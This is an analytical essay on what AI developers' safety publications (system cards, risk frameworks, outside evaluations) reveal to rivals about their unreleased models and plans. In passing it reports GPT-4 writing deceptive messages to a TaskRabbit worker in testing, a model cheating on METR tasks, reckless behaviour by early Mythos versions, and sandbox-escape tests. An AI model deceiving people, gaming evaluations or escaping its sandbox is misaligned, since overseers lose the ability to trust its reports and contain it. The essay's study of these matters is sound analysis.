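# What published safety research reveals about a developer's capability frontier

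## Why rivals read each other's safety research

AI companies publish a good deal about the dangers of their own products. A developer usually releases a new model with a system card, which reports the model's test results, risks and safeguards. Developers also publish research papers on how models misbehave, incident reports, and risk frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set rules for what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Many frameworks use capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A safety publication is any public document like these that is issued for safety reasons.

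Governments and independent evaluators also write safety reports on developers' models. The AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and published their report in December 2024. The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release in 2023.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for reporting tests for such risks. Staff from the competing companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write it. A report can help other developers avoid a risky way of training, and it lets outsiders criticise a risk assessment before the model is released. It can also draw scientists to a problem the company has not solved, and give policymakers something more concrete than a general warning.

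The GPT-4 System Card describes the Alignment Research Center's tests of whether the model could spread and sustain itself without human help. During these tests, the team used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers also examined the model's skill in cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Regulators read these results as evidence about risk, but a competing laboratory can also use them to learn what the model can do and which capabilities OpenAI thought worth checking.

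The competitor would most like to find the developer's capability frontier, which is the most that its best model can do, whether or not the public can use that model. (Shevlane and colleagues use "frontier" more loosely, for the leading models of the whole field.) The best model is often an internal model, one that the developer has trained or uses itself but has not released, so products give outsiders only a lower bound on this frontier. The deployment lag is the time between a capability existing inside the company and outsiders being able to observe it. A safety publication that discusses an internal model shortens this lag.

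Developers do not always know their own capability frontier. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps improved its performance considerably. Evaluators use prompts, tools and extra training to draw out as much of a model's ability as they can, a process called elicitation. A careful dangerous-capability test is therefore meant to measure the most a model can do, which is also what a rival wants to estimate.

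### The worry as its authors put it

Shevlane and colleagues list this problem among the hazards of evaluation, in the same paper that recommends reporting. A developer that shares results before deployment may tip off competitors about a coming improvement, and they may rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Results on dangerous tasks also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a competitor can learn from them that it is falling behind and decide that it has to sacrifice safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues present this as a possibility and give no example of a company that reacted this way. For the point about falling behind, they cite a formal model of technology races.

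The same concern appears between states. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) asked what Americans and Chinese could safely discuss in "track II" dialogues, unofficial meetings where private citizens of rival countries talk about matters their governments find difficult. One danger they examined is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which information about how advanced a country's offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) AI is gets out against its government's intention. They add that a company might have the same worry about what its employees reveal of its internal achievements. The definition excludes information that a government chooses to release. By analogy, a score that a developer prints in a system card is not an unintended disclosure, but what a rival infers from it about an unreleased successor may well be one.

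Guest and Williams think it is unclear whether disclosure speeds up a race to develop AI, and they regard national security as a significantly more robust reason for concern. If everyone knows that a country leads in AI-enabled cyber defence, its rivals can put more money into attack or compete in some other field. If a country accidentally reveals that the AI in its critical infrastructure is fragile, its rivals know where to strike. Rivals who are more certain of a country's military capabilities may also act more boldly. Shevlane and colleagues warn specifically about racing, so Guest and Williams's uncertainty is a reason to treat that warning with some caution.

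*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks that a state runs when it does safety research with a rival. The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It may help the rival more than it helps the state that is ahead. It may expose sensitive information about strategic technology. It may also give a malicious partner an opening, for instance to plant a hidden weakness in shared software.

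The risk of exposing sensitive information, as Bucknall and colleagues describe it, concerns strategic technology other than AI. For example, a study of what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's networks might require a detailed description of those networks, which the country would not want to share. Testing a model's own skill at cyberattack raises a similar difficulty. None of the four risks is quite that a rival learns how good the other side's models are.

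Cooperation can help a rival more than it helps the leader. Students of international politics call what a party gains compared with its rival "relative gains". Suppose a joint project improves the leader's models by two points on some scale and the laggard's by five. Both have better models than before, but the leader has lost three points of its lead. A leader that cares about its lead will refuse such a project even though it would benefit. News about the frontier is different because it doesn't change the leader's models or directly change the laggard's. Any harm to the leader comes through what the laggard does next.

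### Recipe, existence and fear

Much of the public argument about dangerous research concerns information that others could use to build the same technology. Guest and Williams call the spread of such information proliferation and distinguish it from unintended capabilities disclosure. Their example of proliferation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements to steer a model's behaviour. The method makes a model both safer and more useful, so a country that teaches it to a rival helps that rival build better systems.

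A reader can also learn from a safety publication that a model has passed a certain test, or that an internal model can do something no product on the market does. Such a statement doesn't help an engineer build a copy.

The last kind of information is which dangers a developer worries about. If others learn that a developer has begun testing for a particular danger, they may conclude that its models could plausibly pose that danger. If it suddenly strengthens its safeguards, they may draw the same conclusion about risk in general. Guest and Williams observe that even the choice of subject can be read this way. If participants in a discussion keep returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the others may think that somebody has made progress there. Guest and Williams add that this inference may be wrong, since the participants may only have read an alarming article.

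*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) draws similar distinctions for dangerous knowledge of every kind. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the mere demonstration that something can be done. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. For example, if a country's defensive planning concentrates on viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are a promising place to look for weapons. These categories correspond fairly well to recipe, existence and fear, although Bostrom had in mind an adversary who wants to do harm, whereas a competing AI laboratory usually wants only to win.

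These categories overlap in practice. For some AI techniques, a single sentence is the recipe. For example, models do better on many tasks when the prompt includes the words "think step by step". Guest and Williams also point out that some advice on running an evaluation is useful only to those who have a model of a certain ability, so a developer who shares the method implies that it has such a model. Still, a document with every technical detail removed can reveal that a capability exists and that the developer is worried about it, and rules against spreading recipes do not prevent this.

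### Why existence alone is news

Shevlane and colleagues illustrate the point with the atomic bomb, arguing that no secret about it in the 1940s was worth more than the fact that someone could build one. They credit this to Toby Ord, who makes a slightly more cautious claim in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), that feasibility was one of the most important secrets. His reasoning is economic.

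Before 1945 no government knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, or even the order of magnitude of the cost. A government that spent too little would lose its whole investment and get no weapon. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner takes the prize. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomb is worth 30 to a government, the programme costs 10, and its advisers see a one-in-five chance that a bomb can work at all. The expected return is 6, less than the cost, so a prudent government declines. Proof that a bomb works raises the expected return to close to 30, and the same government now funds the programme, even though it has received no designs.

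The Soviet Union roughly followed this pattern, enlarging its atomic programme in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima removed any doubt that a bomb would work. Certainty mattered so much because of the sums at stake. The American programme spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years, once it had full political backing, as in the three years before. At its peak it employed almost one in every thousand people in the country.

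The comparison with AI holds only in part. Ord himself warns that new technologies may develop quite differently, with companies in place of wartime ministries and no total war to drive them. Another difference is that Hiroshima showed rivals an atomic bomb was possible, while AI laboratories can already see from each other's products that large models work. They cannot see how much further the same methods will improve those models, or whether an expensive line of research they are hesitating over has already succeeded elsewhere. A published result from an internal model can settle one of these smaller questions. That reduces the reader's doubt and perhaps saves some months of indecision, but it will rarely change a whole state's budget.

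### Two opposed answers

A rival that has a better idea of where the leader stands after reading the documents could become more reckless or less, and people have seriously defended both answers. Both views start from the same trade-off. Money, researchers and time that go into safety cannot go into making models more capable, and some safety measures make a model less capable as well.

On the pessimistic answer, a rival discovers that it is only a little way behind. Skipping a few weeks of testing might put it in front, so it skips them. The leader sees the gap closing and has a reason to do the same. If the rival had learned nothing from the documents, it might have carried on at its own pace. Shevlane and colleagues fear something similar, but knowing that one is behind is a strong reason to cut corners only if doing so could plausibly close the gap. A developer that is years behind would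 gain very little from skipping the same tests.

The optimistic answer is that accurate information would let a rival ease off if it had been overestimating a developer's capabilities. Guest and Williams call this error a capabilities overestimate. A rival that makes it races against an imagined level and takes risks that the real situation does not call for. The atomic bomb is again an example. Fear that Germany would get the weapon unopposed was a key motive for both the American and the British programmes, yet Ord remarks with some surprise that for much of the war neither seems to have done much spying on German progress. The German team first tried the efficient reactor layout in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops overran it. The Allies had been racing a much slower opponent than the one they feared, although they might not have stopped even if they had known.

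The effect of disclosure on a rival's sense of urgency depends partly on what the rival believed beforehand. Disclosure reduces urgency if the rival had overestimated the developer's capabilities and increases it if the rival had underestimated them. Guest and Williams suspect that states without information tend to overestimate, because security services plan for the worst case. They also give evidence to the contrary. ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, and some people describe AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as China's "Sputnik moment", which implies that Chinese observers had underestimated the field until then.

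Formal theory does not settle whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous. Guest and Williams compare two race models. In one, more disclosure increases the danger, and in the other it does so only where a small lead in performance is likely to decide the winner. Both models treat a developer as a single actor that calculates its expected benefit, which is a strong assumption about a company or a government. They also leave out the chance that rivals misread safeguards, which matters for safety publications in particular. A test score can correct a rival's overestimate, but safeguards can just as easily create one if a developer adds them out of ordinary caution and its competitors conclude that it has built something alarming.

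## What evaluations and research papers show about a developer's models

Anyone can read a developer's safety publications, and some people go to considerable trouble to do so. A translator turned Anthropic's 231-page *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) into a handbook for Chinese-speaking AI practitioners who wanted first-hand material on the model. An analyst at a competing laboratory reading such a card would want to know what the model can do, how exact the figures are, and how long the developer had the model before anyone else heard of it.

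### System cards

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, who were to use it to find and fix security flaws in important software. Most outsiders therefore had to rely on what Anthropic and its testers published about the model. Its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, was the first that Anthropic published for a model it did not put on general sale.

Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores alongside those of Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model. A rival can buy access to Opus 4.6, run its own tests on it, and use the published difference in scores to estimate Mythos Preview's capabilities. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known weakness in real software from a general description, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. Anthropic also used 35 hacking puzzles from Cybench, and Mythos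 Preview solved every one in all ten trials. This perfect score is less informative than the 0.83 because it shows only that the test is too easy for the model.

Anthropic also judged the model against its capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons with the potential for catastrophe. The higher one, CB-2, concerns help for better-equipped teams making new weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed CB-1 and applied strong safeguards anyway. It concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. This conclusion is a very coarse measure of capability, but the reasons for it would be useful to a competitor that sells a research assistant.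 Experts who tested the model thought it was good at combining published knowledge, but overconfident, prone to overcomplicated designs and poor at telling a workable plan from an unworkable one.

Some of the scores are lower than the model's best. In one Anthropic test, models had to make a piece of code run faster. With the standard tools, Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster and the newer Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. With an experimental set of tools, though, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times. Because 399 is Mythos Preview's result with standard tools, a rival can't tell from it how much higher the frontier is.

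The most exact information in the card is the date Anthropic let its staff start using an early version, 24 February, after a 24-hour review of how safely the model behaved. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, so the deployment lag was at least 42 days. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) then provided some of the analysis a rival would otherwise have had to do, comparing the scores with the best that competitors had published. It found a median lead of 13.1 benchmark points on the tests where Mythos Preview was ahead. R&D World also warned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's figures.

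OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities 27 days before it released the model. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before. By the release on 3 September, it was sure that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even on many well-defended systems and without a human directing it at every stage.

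The August announcement gave rivals a category and a warning, and scores followed at the launch. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. A rival who bought access to Astra could not simply check these figures, because OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. The safety publications are therefore a better guide to OpenAI's frontier in cyber capabilities than the product is.

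Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. Rivals hardly needed the card for many purposes, since they could run the public benchmarks themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reported that on one of these benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and Astra 57.9%.

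The card is more useful on subjects where customers run into safeguards. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released its strongest model in two forms, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has fewer of these safeguards. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the new card and differed only modestly on chemical and biological ones. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. A competitor with an ordinary customer account would struggle to establish any of this.

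### Tests by outsiders

Independent testers also measure these models, though often on terms the developer sets. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, had tighter conditions. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

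METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, its time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80% it was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A rival who knows only the first number will overestimate how long the model can work unsupervised.

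Time horizon estimates become less exact near the frontier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate for Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. Because this is only a lower bound, a rival learns that the model is good but has to guess how good. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating by the model.

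The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one such network in three of ten attempts. In May a later saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, luck alone would produce a rise at least this large nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The May result is therefore weak evidence that the model had become more skilled, but much stronger evidence that Anthropic had a newer version, which a rival could not have seen in any product on general sale.

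Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview also gives the results of outside tests, including failures. The model did not finish a range that simulated operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run a model. Its performance on the cyber tests was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic presents the results as a lower bound.

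Chinese institutions also publish safety evaluations. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, reported tests covering seven kinds of frontier risk, including cyber-attack, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and put no model in the red. The tests covered Chinese and American models that were already available to outsiders, so foreign readers learn which dangers the Shanghai researchers take seriously and where they set their limits, but very little about what any Chinese company keeps in-house. Chinese readers of the Mythos Preview card learned much more about an unreleased American model. The Shanghai results are also more than a year old.

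### AI that does AI research

The scores discussed so far describe a model at one moment. Rivals have more reason to care how much a developer's models speed up its own research, because faster research can widen the developer's lead even if rivals work as hard as before.

Anthropic publishes such evidence for safety reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research, which a model crosses, roughly, when it compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company fears a feedback loop in which AI development accelerates itself. *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this acceleration, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

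Evidence about a developer's models increasingly consists of staff opinion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based its finding about the model mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It surveyed 18 for Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. The company concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

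In another survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, on average (geometric mean), as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argued that research as a whole speeds up by much less, partly because testing promising ideas at scale still takes computing power. It put the overall speedup below 2×, and estimated that reaching 2× this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

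Anthropic's figures can also be used to estimate something it did not publish, which is how much AI was speeding up its research. The estimate assumes that research progress rises with a fixed power of staff productivity, the simplest reading of the "elasticity" that Anthropic mentions. If doubling progress takes a fortyfold gain in productivity, the power is log 2 divided by log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain then multiplies progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. On these figures, Anthropic's research in April was going about 30% faster than it would have without AI. The inputs are rough, but the result hardly changes if the required gain is thirtyfold or sixtyfold.

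In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. It gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and notes that its own models made the ratings.

This number is perhaps the most relevant to a race in these documents, because a rival who had assumed a steady gap might conclude from it that the gap is about to widen. The index measures the share of the work that Claude leads, though, not the speed of the research. If that work took no time and everything else went on at its old pace, the research would finish in 74% of the time, about 1.35 times as fast. This treats the index as a share of working time, which may not be right. The true effect could be smaller,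 because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude generates more code at Anthropic. The Opus 5.5 card is consistent with this, since the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

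### What developers reveal by the way

A developer sometimes discloses something important while arguing about something else. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had to explain why its models had recently been improving faster. It had combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score and found that the score had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. To argue that AI had not caused this, Anthropic wrote that the gains it could identify came from human research and that it had interviewed the people involved. It would not describe the advance publicly because the details were "research-sensitive", but it gave external reviewers more detail.

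A competitor reading that passage learns that some line of research at Anthropic has worked well enough to change the company's trend, but not which one.

Published examples can also reveal information about a developer. To illustrate Mythos Preview's weaknesses, Anthropic published extracts from its employees' sessions with the model. In one, an employee asks for a tutorial on adapting GPU optimisations to a different kind of AI chip. Anthropic blacked out the technical details, but a reader can still infer that its engineers move work between types of hardware. The card also describes reckless behaviour by early versions of the model. A rival can learn from this account that Anthropic's staff had used those versions extensively, that some outside pilot users also had them, and that some of the most effective changes to the training came late.

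In its overview of Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had secured its internal work on "Astra and similar models", and elsewhere it referred to "Astra class models". These plurals are only a hint, but a rival might well read them as a sign that OpenAI has more than one model at this level. OpenAI also tested Astra's behaviour in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that OpenAI's staff use such agents heavily and that the company keeps good records of what they ask for. OpenAI also keeps adding to the card itself. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

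Research papers can reveal training runs that outsiders could not have examined through any product. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published joint work that drew on an experimental run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote about the safety of long-horizon models, which work on a task for long stretches, and so revealed that it had such models and had watched them at work. Both disclosures show where the company is putting its effort, though neither would help an engineer much.

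Interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model, can also reveal something about a developer's capabilities when it studies a current commercial model. Anthropic's researchers studied Mythos Preview's internal activity across a large number of transcripts from its reinforcement learning. They also examined how the later stages of training changed the internal signals connected with forbidden actions. A rival learns from these findings that Anthropic keeps such transcripts and can apply its interpretability tools to its newest model at scale, but doesn't learn the model's size or design.

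### One developer's frontier over 2026

Anthropic usually states in a system card whether the new model moves the company's frontier. Its policy requires a discussion whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. An analyst can therefore build a timeline of Anthropic's frontier, mostly from the company's own safety documents.

The frontier line begins in February with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) do not extend it, because Anthropic judged that none of these models advanced on its best existing ones. The frontier did move in June, when Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic described Mythos 5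 as the most capable model it had ever trained.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers another internal model, called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it did not intend to release, but its staff use it heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

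| Published (2026) | Model | On general sale | What Anthropic disclosed about its frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Yes | Starting point |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | No | A "striking leap" over Opus 4.6; in internal use since 24 February |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Yes | No advance |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Fable 5 only | The most capable model it had trained |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Yes | No advance |
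| 24 July | Opus 5 | Yes | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| 14 August | Model 2 | No | More capable than Mythos 5; in heavy internal use |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 only | Advances the frontier |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Yes | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research |

Product releases alone would have dated the first big step too late. Anthropic had no Mythos-class model on general sale until Fable 5 in June, more than three months after its staff began using Mythos Preview. Readers of the April card could date the step about two months earlier than the product release suggested. The lag for Model 2 was at least 30 days. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on his blog thezvi, that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, so Model 2 presumably existed by then.

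The table puts the models in order, but the distances between them are much harder to judge. Mowshowitz also quotes scores from a test of how well each model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, although Anthropic considered it more capable overall. An analyst who used the jump to 62.8% to measure Anthropic's latest advance would be relying heavily on one test. The order of Mythos 5.1 and Model 2 is also uncertain. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most capable model in September, but a reader can't tell whether that comparison included Model 2 or whether the two are related.

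Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos Preview only in general terms, as a mix of public and private material and text generated by other models. The card calls computing power a key ingredient of progress but doesn't say how much was used, and it omits the model's parameter count and training cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, but that figure doesn't describe Anthropic's own expenses. Model 2 has no public price.

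Reliability is also hard to estimate. In one session in the Mythos Preview card, an employee caught four factual errors over 38 turns and was still finding mistakes after twice asking the model to check its facts. Anthropic considered such problems broadly representative but gave no rate for them. Without a rate, it is harder for a rival to judge how much work Anthropic can hand over to its models. A model that needs this much checking speeds up research less than its test scores suggest, and Anthropic's own engineers can measure the difference far better than outsiders can.

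## What safety rules and threat models show about fears and plans

A system card covers models that a developer has already tested, while a risk framework deals with future ones. A competitor can read the framework's list of dangers as a rough guide to where the developer expects its capability frontier to go. Some of the framework's rules also describe how the developer will behave when a rival is close behind.

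### The dangers a developer prepares for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each category has a High level, at which OpenAI promises safeguards before release, and a Critical level, at which it promises them during development as well. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards the Critical level would need, and it promised to halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had.

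A rival can infer something about OpenAI's pace from one of these definitions. Self-improvement becomes Critical if, for several months running, AI lets OpenAI produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, so it apparently estimated that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024.

Leaving a danger out of a safety framework doesn't mean the company's models are weak in that area. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it thought the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list of research topics, partly because it could not study them fully without classified information.

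Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two are the chemical and biological ones already described. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, and the fourth concerns automated research. None covers cyber-attacks, where Anthropic's system cards report some of its most striking results, so a rival who inferred Anthropic's strengths from the thresholds would miss one of the largest.

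Revisions can be more informative than the list. Anthropic rewrote the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version says the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. A competitor might infer that Anthropic's staff think this could soon happen, or may even be happening already. The inference is weak, because careful drafters also cover cases they never expect to occur.

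In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory includes self-replication in its list of frontier risks, while OpenAI and Anthropic now give it less weight. OpenAI moved it to the research list in 2025, and Anthropic had reduced a similar threshold to a "checkpoint" in 2024, after deciding that the abilities it described did not call for stronger safeguards. Cyber-attack appears on the Shanghai and OpenAI lists but not on Anthropic's. All three include AI that does AI research, which probably reflects a shared worry more than anyone's progress.

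### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set the safeguards required at each capability level, whatever other companies did. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

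Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, ties the remaining promises to what competitors do. They cover only models past the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead", which it doesn't define in months.

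Suppose Anthropic counts a lead of at least two months as significant. Its model crosses the threshold on 1 January, its nearest rival will cross it on 1 July, and the safety work will take five months. Anthropic's six-month lead shrinks by a month for every month it waits, so only two months remain by the start of May. Its promise to delay then lapses, about a month before the safety work is finished. In general, the longest delay Anthropic has promised is its lead minus the smallest lead it counts as significant. If its lead is one month, it has promised no delay under this rule.

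Suppose that on 1 February the rival publishes a system card showing that it will reach the threshold by mid-March. Anthropic's lead is now about six weeks, so the promise lapses that day, three months early, even though nothing about Anthropic's own model or safeguards has changed. If the rival published nothing, Anthropic might lack the clear evidence it needs for the promise to apply. A rival that wanted Anthropic to wait would do best to publish unimpressive results, so Anthropic has a reason to distrust such results.

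A rival's safety publications can also lengthen a delay. Anthropic separately promises to match or exceed its competitors' safeguards, and to wait until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. So if Anthropic's lead is one month, a convincing account of the rival's safeguards could oblige it to pause even though its lead would not. But the promise doesn't apply if even one of these competitors has poor safeguards, or has good ones that it keeps secret.

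Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, so these rules are a minimum. If it goes ahead when the risk across the industry is high, partly because it judges that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about how its current and future models compare with competitors'. Rivals could then read Anthropic's own estimate of the capability gap, except for anything it redacts.

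OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's safeguards, not on how close the rival is. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework is stricter than that statement suggests. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and may then relax its safeguards in that area only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show this.

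The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it also makes OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of whichever company is least careful. If a third company released a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own within those conditions. If that model was also past Anthropic's automated-research threshold, Anthropic would no longer have to match anyone.

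Rivals can't be sure that this clause will last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had concluded that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

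### Whether to believe a stated plan

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for promises that cost nothing to make. A rival learns little from such a promise, because a company can publish it whether or not it means to keep it. A costly signal is an action expensive enough that a party with different intentions would be unwilling to copy it.

The record of the frameworks gives some reason for doubt. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after warning that Astra might already be there. Anthropic kept its pause promise for more than two years, then dropped it before anything had tested whether the company would comply. This drew some criticism, including from PC Gamer, which called the pause a "core commitment", but Anthropic evidently thought the freedom was worth the embarrassment.

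In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. These adversaries fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. A government that expects a rival to gain such an advantage might start a war to prevent it, or develop AI recklessly to keep up. Company documents matter here because foreign governments may not distinguish companies from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American power.

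Patell and Guest model this as a game between a leader and a laggard. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and the laggard then decides whether to attack. If the laggard doesn't attack, the leader gets its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Only an aggressive leader gains from exploiting it.

In an example with invented numbers, each side loses 20 in a war, and peace is worth 0 to both. If the leader exploits the laggard, the laggard loses 100 and an aggressive leader gains 50. The laggard will attack if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20%, because its expected loss from not attacking is then greater than the 20 it would lose in a war.

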